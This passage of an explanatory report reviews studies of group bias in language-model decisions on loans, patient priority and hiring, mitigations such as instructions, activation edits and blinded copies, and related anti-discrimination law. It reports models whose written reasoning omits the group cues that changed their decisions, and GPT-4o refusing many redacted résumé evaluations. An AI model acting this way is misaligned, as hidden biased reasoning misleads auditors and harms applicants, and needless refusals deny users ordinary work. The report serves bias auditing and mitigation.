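This shows that many models will guess when asked, but not that they do so unprompted. The researchers also offered only two options for each trait, and a model forced to choose between "Black" and "White" may pick "White" just because it is more common. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Panda and colleagues had three models answer each question once with no mention of the writer and again with the writer's gender stated. The answer given without a stated gender was slightly more similar to the one for the gender the model had guessed,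 but the topic of the question might have influenced both the guess and the answer.

An instruction to decline when evidence is lacking removed most of the guesses. It's unclear whether the instruction changes more than the stated guesses, since a model can stop stating a guess and still write as if it were true.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* includes a loan-pricing study that tested whether an indirect cue to race affects a decision. Five open models, current in July 2024, suggested interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. One version of the file stated the applicant's race. Another gave only the university they had attended, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young (BYU), where fewer than 1% of students are Black. The file also listed income, credit score, loan size and other financial details. The table shows how much higher the suggested rates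 were for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Model | Race stated | University only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

On average, the university had half the effect of stated race. In three of the five models, the university's effect was larger than the 6.5-point racial gap that an earlier study found among human lenders after adjusting for similar financial details. Results were more erratic when the file contained only a credit score and the group signal. In that case, Command R charged applicants described as Black 97 points less.

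Howard and BYU students differ in more than race. For example, almost all BYU students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. To check whether the models were treating the university as a sign of race, the researchers looked at the models' internal activity. They report that mentioning the university activated the same layers as explicitly stating race, which suggests proxy reconstruction. But the experiment has no repayment data, so it can't show how much weight, if any, the university should get.

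### Comparing the weight with the evidence

Wu and Xiao (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* by inventing the patients, so they knew exactly what each field predicted. They tested four models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.7-max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The model sees two simulated patients and chooses which one to prioritise. In the main version, each patient has twelve numeric fields. Eight always help to determine the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two groups. The model never learns that the groups exist. Wu and Xiao vary how much the proxies add to true risk, from nothing to about a third of the variation between patients. Before choosing, the model reads the fields and risk scores of 80 other patients, with an instruction to work out the pattern.

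To measure how much the model relies on the proxies, Wu and Xiao change one patient's group and keep the eight risk fields and the other patient the same. As a simplified example, suppose a proxy is the sum of a personal part, 0.4 for this patient, and a group part, which is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The proxy is then 0.4 in one version and 1.4 in the other. If the model picks this patient 39% of the time with the first group's values and 60% with the second group's, its reliance on the proxies is 21 percentage points. Wu and Xiao average this difference over 99 pairs of patients and show each pair in both orders, because the order affects which patient some models tend to pick.

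A name-swap audit would stop at this number. Wu and Xiao compare it with two references:

- The full-information reference knows the true weights and always picks the patient at higher risk. Its reliance is exactly zero when the proxies predict nothing.
- The reference learner is a standard statistical method, Bayesian linear regression, fitted to the same 80 examples that the model reads. It doesn't know in advance which fields are useless, so it shows what someone could reasonably conclude from that much data.

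When the proxies predicted nothing, both references had an average reliance of zero. The models' reliance was 21 points for Sonnet, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT. A simple regression learned to ignore the proxies from the same 80 examples the models were given.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps. The learner's reliance rose from 0 to 4, 13 and 23 points. They summarised each model's response by fitting a line:

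model's reliance = constant + slope × learner's reliance

A slope of 1 would mean the model adjusted as much as the learner did. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so when the learner's reliance rose by 23 points, theirs rose by about one. GPT's slope was also close to zero in the main comparison. When Wu and Xiao ran GPT twice more, the slope was 0.28, with reliance of 21, 26, 31 and 28 points at the four steps.

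DeepSeek's reliance on the proxies was 24 points when they were useless and 21 points when the learner's reliance was 23 points. An auditor using an ordinary paired test would see only the changed decisions and treat both results as the same behaviour, even though the first is almost entirely error and the second is about right.

### Neither blind nor calibrated

The models never saw the group, so they followed the narrow form of the group-blind rule, as the lender with the postcode did. But a patient's hidden group still changed their chance of priority by more than 20 percentage points. A developer who adopted the rule to stop group from affecting people's chances would consider this a failure. The postcode at least helped the lender predict repayment, whereas the useless proxies gave the models no information about who was sicker.

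The models didn't follow the calibrated rule either. Strictly, calibration applies to scores, and these models only made choices. But a score that rises with a field unrelated to risk and higher in group B would not be calibrated within each group. Among patients with the same score, those in B would be healthier on average, because the field raised their scores without reflecting any added risk. When the proxies did predict risk, the models could come close to the right weight, but only because it was then close to the one they were already using.

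Measuring accuracy wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. In one test, the four models differed by 17 points in their reliance on the proxies but by only about two points in accuracy. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide in the audit of personal loans by Coots and colleagues.

### Why the models used fields that predicted nothing

One explanation is that the models treat bigger numbers as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy's values into four bands, labelled "level 1" to "level 4" in one version and with arbitrary two-letter codes in the other. Both versions contain the same information, but only the levels have an obvious direction. The table gives reliance in percentage points when the proxies predicted nothing.

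| Model | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

All four models relied more on the levels than on the codes, though the difference for DeepSeek could be chance. This explains only part of the excess, since Qwen's reliance on the codes was still 10 points. But it shows that a model can disadvantage a group without any belief about that group. This could happen if a hospital gives a model a neighbourhood deprivation score from 1 to 10 that differs by race, even if the score doesn't help predict who is sicker.

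The names of the fields mattered too. Wu and Xiao gave the same useless numbers either the names of medical measurements or social names such as "community health index". Without the 80 examples, the social names lowered reliance in every model, by 7 points in DeepSeek and 21 in Sonnet. Developers may have trained the models to be cautious about such fields, but the names also changed what the numbers meant, since a high community health index suggests that a patient needs less help. Adding the examples removed most of this effect in Sonnet, whose reliance on the socially named fields rose from about zero to 19 points. It was still 16 points when Wu and Xiao adjusted the examples so that no proxy had any linear correlation with risk.

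The examples changed how much the models relied on the proxies, but the changes did not match the evidence in the examples, so showing a model real cases may not correct its assumptions.

### A test on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also used records of US diabetes patients from 1999 to 2008, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The risk rule was based on nine clinical fields and actual readmissions within 30 days. It did not use the two proxies, which were who paid for the patient's care and how the patient came to be admitted. Sonnet never saw the patients' race, which Wu and Xiao used only to work out which payer and admission source a similar patient of the other race might have had.

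Replacing these fields changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points on average over 1,200 pairs, compared with 1.3 for the reference learner. The replacement matched the original in most pairs, but even in the 379 where it differed, the effect was only 0.5 points. A list of payers has no natural order, so this fits the idea that models overuse fields with an obvious direction.

In a further check, Wu and Xiao switched one patient in each pair from private insurance to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. They changed the risk rule so that the switch justified a shift of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points. So Sonnet can put far too much weight on a field without a natural order, and a near-zero average in one test doesn't mean it ignores the field. Wu and Xiao can't explain why the first effect was so small.

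### How far the results reach

The simulated task is simpler than real decisions, which involve text and fields that interact. Wu and Xiao tested one set of social names and ran the hospital test on one model. Results for single conditions also vary between runs. GPT's reliance on the useless proxies was 29 points in the main comparison and 21 in the repeat. DeepSeek's reliance fell from 24 points to about 3 among the pairs where its choices didn't depend on which patient came first, although those pairs may be unusual in other ways. Nobody gave the same task to doctors, who might also read higher numbers as greater need.

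The finding that models overused proxies with no predictive value is more reliable than any of the exact figures. In two newly generated populations, DeepSeek and Qwen again relied on such proxies in all 16 conditions, with effects of 7 to 27 points, and again adjusted far too little when the proxies became predictive.

Two changes to the task stopped the proxies from affecting Sonnet's choices. When most pairs of patients differed clearly in risk, the other fields determined which patient came first. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the weight of each field, Sonnet applied the rule, and swapping the proxies didn't change its choices. A hospital with good outcome records could fit the weights itself and put them in the prompt, though it would then need the language model mainly to read the files. A company that builds a general-purpose model can't do this for every user because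 it lacks their outcome data.

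## What happens when a language model is told to ignore group

An organisation that can't fit its own weights can still add a sentence to the prompt, such as "ignore the applicant's race and sex". This is the easiest way to give a language model a group-blind rule, and it works through any interface, even when the developer keeps the model's weights private. The alternatives are to remove group from the file, edit the model's internal activations, or change what the prompt tells the model to reward.

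### An early success

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, found that instructions to ignore group worked well on Claude 2.0. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage or award a scholarship. They filled in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude would answer "yes".

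They measured gaps in logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 98% is about 4. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a move from 98% to 99.7% counts about as much as a move from 50% to 88%.

Without extra instructions, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues then added sentences to the end of the prompts. In one version, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they told it that a technical quirk had left protected traits in the profile, and asked it to decide as if those traits had been redacted. Each version cut the average gap to about 0.15 logits, enough to move a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original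 ones, so the researchers concluded that the added sentences removed most of the discrimination without distorting the decisions much.

Correlation is a weak check on distortion, though. If a sentence made every answer 3 logits more favourable, the correlation would be perfect even though many refusals would turn into approvals. The original decisions are also a poor standard for blindness, because group influenced them.

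The test prompts also had faults. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, checked sets of prompts that should have been identical except for race and found that 91% differed in other ways. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit was "elderly" in the version about a white woman and "young" in the one about a Hispanic woman. These differences make the size of the original gaps doubtful. They matter less for the effect of the added sentences, because Tamkin and colleagues used the same prompts with and without them.

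### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Tamkin and colleagues warned that their paragraph-long descriptions might not represent real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this with 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and the model decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and most results are averages over the four.

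With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points on average and 15 for a single instruction.

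Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or restore it. When the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. An employer who tested one version of the prompt and found no gap would therefore know little about whether another version would produce one.

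Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted a possible cause, the passages about people from all backgrounds in the text from Meta's careers page. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also finds that language models favour women and Black candidates, but penalise disabled ones.

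The four instructions did not all express the same rule. Two explicitly prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups. Another was to check whether a missing requirement was an arbitrary filter that might exclude protected groups, which encourages the model to think about group. The averages therefore mix failures to follow a group-blind rule with responses to a different instruction.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, a small gap that would mainly affect candidates close to a cut-off. The researchers then told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and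 to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Overall, this made no meaningful difference. The standardised gap fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by about half in DeepSeek-V3, but it grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Colleges as a signal, and reasoning that leaves group out

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White and in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, despite the instructions against bias. In the loan-pricing test described earlier, other models charged Howard graduates more, so the same college can help or hurt an applicant depending on the task.

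An employer may not be able to catch such effects by reading the model's reasoning. In settings where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none when they checked the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, on the 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's group.

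In one pair, the same résumé described a long career in military and government IT. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it cited the same background as a lack of modern technology experience and rejected him. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so the problem is visible only when they are compared. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generalizes this comparison by changing one feature of a file at a time and reporting the features that affect decisions without appearing in the model's reasoning. It applies this method to hiring, loans and university admissions.

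### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks proposed changing the model's internal processing instead of its instructions. As a language model reads, each layer of the network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so an activation's position along the direction shows how strongly the concept is present. The edit finds the directions for race and gender and gives every file the same position on them:

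1. Run the model on artificial decision prompts about White and Black people, and average the activations for each group. Do the same for men and women.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a real file, shift each activation v to that midpoint.

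In symbols, the last step for one direction is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the activation's position along u. Suppose texts about White people average 4 on the race direction and texts about Black people average 2, so that b is 3. A file at 4.4 moves to 3, and so does a file at 1.8. Whatever lies at right angles to the direction stays as it was. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender in every layer and at every position in the text. Like train-then-mask, the edit gives everyone the same value for group, but it acts on the model's own representation of group and not on a field in the file.

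The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5, including in the prompts with company details and strict selection. It also worked when only a college hinted at race, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using names and pronouns in unrelated artificial prompts. This is their best evidence that the models were treating Howard and Morehouse as signs of race, not just as different colleges.

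The table shows how much general ability each model lost, measured by the MMLU test of academic knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompt included realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
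| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost about a point or less in ability. The change in acceptance rates is more worrying. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute the change in rates mainly to the removal of bias, but closing a 12-point gap by moving both groups to a rate between their old ones would change the average by at most 6 points. The edit therefore seems to have changed how Gemma-3 12B judged everyone.

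The method also requires access to the model's internals. An employer can use it on an open model, but only Anthropic could apply it to Claude, and only OpenAI to GPT. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and each additional trait would need its own directions.

### Equal treatment on average is not blindness

Most of these studies judge success by the gap between groups. A model can close that gap and still decide differently than it would if it had never known anyone's group. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of approving a loan file that doesn't mention race, or 0 logits. If the file mentions race, the model's answer is 2 logits for a Black applicant and 1 for a White applicant. If the model is also told to ignore race, its answer is 4 logits for both. The instruction reduces the gap between groups from 1 logit to 0, but it increases the average distance from the blind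 answer from 1.5 logits to 4. The model now approves 98% of these applicants, compared with the 50% it would approve if it didn't know their race.

Christian and Mazor found this pattern in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They rewrote 65 of the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues as templates, so that versions of a scenario differed only in race, gender and the related grammar. Four races and two genders gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts, the blind versions, mentioned neither trait and referred to the person as "they". The researchers then averaged the absolute differences between each model's answers to the 520 prompts and its answers to the matching blind versions.

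| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 logits | 3.85 logits |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions narrowed the average gaps between groups, though both models still favoured Black people under the first three. But every instruction also moved the answers further from the blind ones. Telling the model to decide as if it didn't know the person's race or gender, the most literal request for blindness, had the worst result.

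The difference is clearest in the last row, where the researchers gave each model the full scenario, then a correctly redacted copy, and asked it to pretend it had never seen the original. The answers no longer differed significantly by race or gender, so both models would have passed an ordinary audit. But GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 logits from its blind answers and on average too favourable, while Qwen's were on average too harsh.

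If such a shift is the same for everyone, an employer who takes the ten best candidates will still hire the same ten people, but a lender with a fixed threshold will make different loans. The shifts weren't always the same for everyone. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without any instruction and disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women without any instruction and disfavoured them when told not to discriminate. Because these two reversals go in opposite directions, they can cancel out in an average.

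The distances in the table don't show how many people would get a different answer. If a model already gives "yes" a 99% probability, a shift of 3.85 logits raises it to 99.98%, and the decision doesn't change. The instructions also changed the wording of the question, which can affect a model's answers even when no group is mentioned, so some of the distance may have nothing to do with race or gender. Both models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first.

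Equal results can also hide differences inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified internal signals of a candidate's expertise and showed that changing them changed the hiring rate. These signals differed between demographic groups, although the hiring rates did not differ significantly. Equal hiring rates in one test therefore don't guarantee equal treatment under a different prompt.

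### Asking a copy that never saw the group

People have the same difficulty. Someone who knows the outcome of an event tends to misjudge what they would have predicted beforehand, even when they try to correct for it. But anyone can easily find out what a language model would decide without a given fact by running the same model on a file that leaves it out.

Christian and Mazor therefore gave the two models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. Each model reads the full file and writes a version without race or gender. The copy, which has no access to the conversation, answers this redacted prompt. The original model then reads the copy's answer and makes the final decision.

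When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they used it too rarely. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked to decide as if they didn't know the person's race or gender, Qwen called it in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never called it. GPT-4.1's redactions never stated the person's race or gender, but 18% to 33% of them left in gendered pronouns, as did most of Qwen's.

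To find out what the models would do with a properly blind answer, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves. Let q be the copy's probability of answering "yes". The final probability is then

P(yes) = q · P(yes | copy: yes) + (1 − q) · P(yes | copy: no)

For example, suppose the copy approves 60% of the time, and the original model agrees with the copy 95% of the time, whichever answer it gives. The final probability of approval is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, close to the blind copy's 60%. The decision doesn't depend on the person's race or gender as long as the rate of agreement doesn't.

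Both models overwhelmingly deferred to the copy. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than under any other method or with no instruction, and no longer differed significantly by group. Christian and Mazor give exact rates of deference only for a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. In that experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else, and the copy wasn't told which party was the user. Qwen followed the copy in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. GPT-4.1 did so more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it hadn't (76%), so it still favoured the user somewhat.

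An organisation that wants strict blindness can skip the last step and use the model's answer to the redacted file. Letting the original model decide is useful if group is sometimes relevant, as it may be in a medical case. It also leaves a record that an auditor can read of each time the original model's decision differed from its blind copy's. This requires at least one more run of the model for every decision.

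A blinded copy can be no better than a blind rule. In Case 1, it would turn away the same good borrowers that the blind lender does. Christian and Mazor define a fair decision as one made without knowledge of race or gender, so their experiment can't show whether the blind answers were more accurate. Testing that would require a comparison with real or simulated outcomes, like the one Wu and Xiao made.

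### What redaction leaves in the file

In the experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, which the instruction had failed to do. The male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical. The result confirms that the models were responding to the name, but it can't show how well redaction works on real files, in which men and women also describe different lives.

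Redacting names also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the cases. The researchers used an automatic filter that replaced each name with a placeholder marking it as private, which apparently set off the model's safety filter. A neutral label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid this, but an employer would have to test it.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied what group information remains in a résumé without a name. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. For instance, a Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a male candidate might build computers. The qualifications stayed the same across all 40 versions of each résumé.

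The 18 models tested could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. The details also affected decisions, which generally favoured those associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. In the American audits, by contrast, most recent models favoured women. Asking for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the disparities, and in some models it increased them.

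Tan and colleagues then removed the details one kind at a time. Gemini 3 Flash could still identify ethnicity almost perfectly when only the languages were left. When those were removed too, its score fell to 0.13, from 0.97 on the full résumés. Because the researchers always removed the languages last, the test doesn't show how much the other details reveal on their own, or whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the languages. *Beyond the Name* (2026) uses 620 résumés in which every version lists the same languages. Models still recovered the candidates' group from the rest of the text, at an overall rate of 0.757.

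These résumés contain deliberate stereotypes, so the figures probably overstate how much a typical résumé reveals. Yet the real teaching applications in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues also contained clues to applicants' groups. Some languages may add more. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) points out that German marks gender in its grammar, so a job title alone can show whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

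A stricter filter could also delete hobbies, languages and colleges, but a hospital may need a nurse who speaks Malay. An applicant's languages, like the postcode in the lender's case, may be a proxy for group and also contain real information. A blinded copy doesn't solve this problem, because its input still includes whatever the redaction leaves in. The activation edit might, since it also removed the effect of colleges, but Karvonen and Marks didn't test it on languages or hobbies.

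### A hiring game with a bonus for variety

In all the experiments described so far, the model judged each file separately. A model working as an agent may make many decisions in a row and see how each one turns out. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this with a hiring game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025). Princeton researchers presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026.

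The model plays a consultant who recommends people for 40 jobs in an invented city. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. Each job has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, and the model gets no other information about them. After each choice, it is told whether the hire worked out. A good hire earns 1 point and a bad one earns 0, and the prompt says that more points will bring a larger bonus. The points are only text in the conversation, and nobody retrained the models on them. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

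The researchers measured how far the model sorted groups into different kinds of work using the entropy of each group's jobs, which is 2 bits if the group's members are spread evenly over the four job classes and 0 if they all work in one. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy. Choosing at random gives an index of about 0.25 rather than 0, because a small number of hires rarely spreads out evenly by chance.

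People who played the same game scored 0.84. The leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.79 and OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors. The groups that ended up in each kind of job varied from one run to the next, so the models weren't repeating a stereotype from their training data. After someone they hired from one group succeeded as a doctor, they kept choosing that group for similar jobs.

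This behaviour did not lower the models' scores, because every applicant had the same chance of success and any way of choosing would earn about 36 points in 40 rounds. An instruction to make as many good hires as possible therefore gave the models no reason to spread the jobs more evenly or to find out whether the other groups were just as good.

Wu and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt. One added "Try to be fair in your decisions." Others told the model that it valued equality and fairness, or that the city valued diversity. These sometimes reduced the sorting, but by much less than the fourth change, an extra payment for variety. On top of the point for a good hire, the model earned

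1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group whom it had already hired for that class of job. The first hire from a group earns 1 extra point, the next earns half a point and the one after that a third. With the bonus, almost all the models sorted less than random choice would, and less than people who had the same incentive. Gemini was the exception.

The size of the bonus helps to explain this. If each class has ten vacancies, filling each class from a single group earns about 12 extra points over the whole game, and spreading the jobs evenly earns about 27. The instruction to be fair offers no points and is vague. It could mean choosing at random, giving each group an equal share or picking whichever group has done best so far. Wu and colleagues didn't test an instruction as precise as the bonus, such as "give each group a quarter of every kind of job", so it remains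 unclear whether the models needed a reward or just a clear definition.

The bonus is a result-equalising rule, not a group-blind one, and it worked by making the model rely more on group. Group was the only thing that distinguished the applicants, so a blind model could only have chosen at random. To spread jobs more evenly than chance would, a model has to track how many people it has hired from each group.

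When groups really differ, such a bonus can lead to worse hires. Suppose people from one group succeed as doctors 90% of the time and everyone else 50%, and the model has already hired one doctor from the stronger group. Including the bonus, another hire from that group is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points on average, while a first hire from another group is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The model would score higher by choosing the applicant who is less likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues ran a version of the game in which each group was suited to one class of job, and the bonus lowered the success rate. They see this as the method's main limit, because whoever writes the prompt often doesn't know in advance whether the groups differ.

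## When the law forbids using group membership even if it predicts

An outcome-calibrated rule may need to use race or sex, and US and European law often forbid this even when nobody disputes the statistics.

### Pensions and life expectancy

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and the average woman's pension therefore cost more. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination.

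The Court accepted the mortality figures but began its argument with the wording of Title VII, which protects "any individual". Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, and they would have taken home smaller paychecks because of their sex, with nothing in retirement to make up for it. The Court wrote that even "a true generalization about the class" is not enough to disqualify someone it doesn't fit.

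The Department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. They would, but the subsidy would be small in this case. If everyone earned the same and a woman's pension cost 14.84% more, a common contribution would be 2.5% higher than men had paid and 10.8% lower than women had paid. The Court replied that group insurance always involves such subsidies, since healthy members pay for the care of sick ones. Congress had decided that employers may not group people by sex, just as they may not group them by race, even though actuaries could no doubt find differences in life expectancy by race too. Title VII also has no exception for practices that reflect real differences in cost.

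The Department also argued that it was charging for longevity, not sex. The Court rejected this because the Department had estimated longevity from sex alone. A developer who labels a score "risk" would have the same problem if two people's scores differed only because of their group.

Chief Justice Burger dissented on the main question. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, so it doesn't need to rely on averages. But nobody can predict when a particular employee will die, and Burger thought an employer should be free to use reliable statistics in such cases. The lender in Case 1 could make the same argument, because nothing in the file shows which of the 500 short-history applicants in group B will repay.

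The ruling still allowed employers to set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market, where insurers still based payments on sex. *Equality in Pension Plans* describes how the Court limited this option in 1983 in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*. Arizona let its employees buy a monthly income for life from companies the state had selected. All of those companies used separate mortality tables for men and women, so women received less per month, and the Court held this unlawful too.

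### Insurance prices in Europe

European law went further by covering insurance sold on the open market. A 2004 directive prohibited sex-based differences in individuals' premiums and benefits under new insurance contracts, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). However, member states could exempt insurers if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. This exemption was close to an outcome-calibrated rule.

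The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's version of the exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums for men and women, and that an exemption with no end date could prevent this indefinitely. It did not find that the insurers' data were wrong.

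The law firm CMS predicted in *Insurance*, its briefing on the ruling, that ending sex-based pricing would raise car insurance premiums for women, who have fewer accidents on average, and reduce annuities for men, who die sooner. The European insurers' federation warned that prices could rise for several groups, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). Both are forecasts, and the federation had an interest in the outcome, so they are weak evidence of what insurers later charged.

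The federation's warning could come true, at least in theory. Suppose an insurer covers 100 women who cost €400 a year each and 100 men who cost €600. A single price of €500 covers its costs. If 20 of the women then cancel because €500 is too much, the insurer has to charge €511 to break even, so the remaining women pay more than before. This is less likely with car insurance, which drivers have to buy, than with life insurance. Insurers could also give more weight to factors that correlate with sex, such as occupation or type of car, and the average premiums of men and women might then still differ.

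### Pass marks in hiring

The US ban on adjusting test scores arose from a dispute about a rule that equalised results across ethnic groups. In the 1940s the US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery for job-seekers. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* recounts that the Service later compared each person only with others in their own ethnic group, so a Black applicant in the top 10% of Black applicants got the same percentile as a white applicant in the top 10% of white applicants. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping this practice, on the grounds that minority applicants would otherwise face more false rejections. The Department of Justice had already challenged it in 1986 as disparate treatment, and Congress prohibited it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

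Under the ban, now part of Title VII in the US Code, an employer selecting people for jobs or promotions may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy, so it also covers the calibrated rule.

The first Phelps example, where mean quality is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, shows how. An A applicant who scores 70 has an estimated quality of 66, while a B applicant has to score about 77 to reach the same estimate. The table keeps A's pass mark at 70 and uses the earlier standard deviation of 10 for quality.

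| How the employer sets B's pass mark | Pass mark for A | Pass mark for B | Share of A who pass | Share of B who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark for everyone | 70 | 70 | 22% | 6% |
| Same estimated quality (calibrated) | 70 | 77 | 22% | 2% |
| Same percentile within each group | 70 | 60 | 22% | 22% |

If A and B are racial groups, only the first row is lawful. The calibrated employer would still break the law if it converted every score into an estimate of quality and required 66 from everyone, because it would then be adjusting scores by race instead of cutoffs. Here the ban denies B a lower pass mark, but it also protects B from a higher one.

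If the short job history in Case 1 were instead a low test score, the same ban would hurt B. The employer would like to hire the 500 low scorers in B and reject the 200 in A, who would do worse. The law forbids this, and if the employer treats all 700 alike, it will reject them all.

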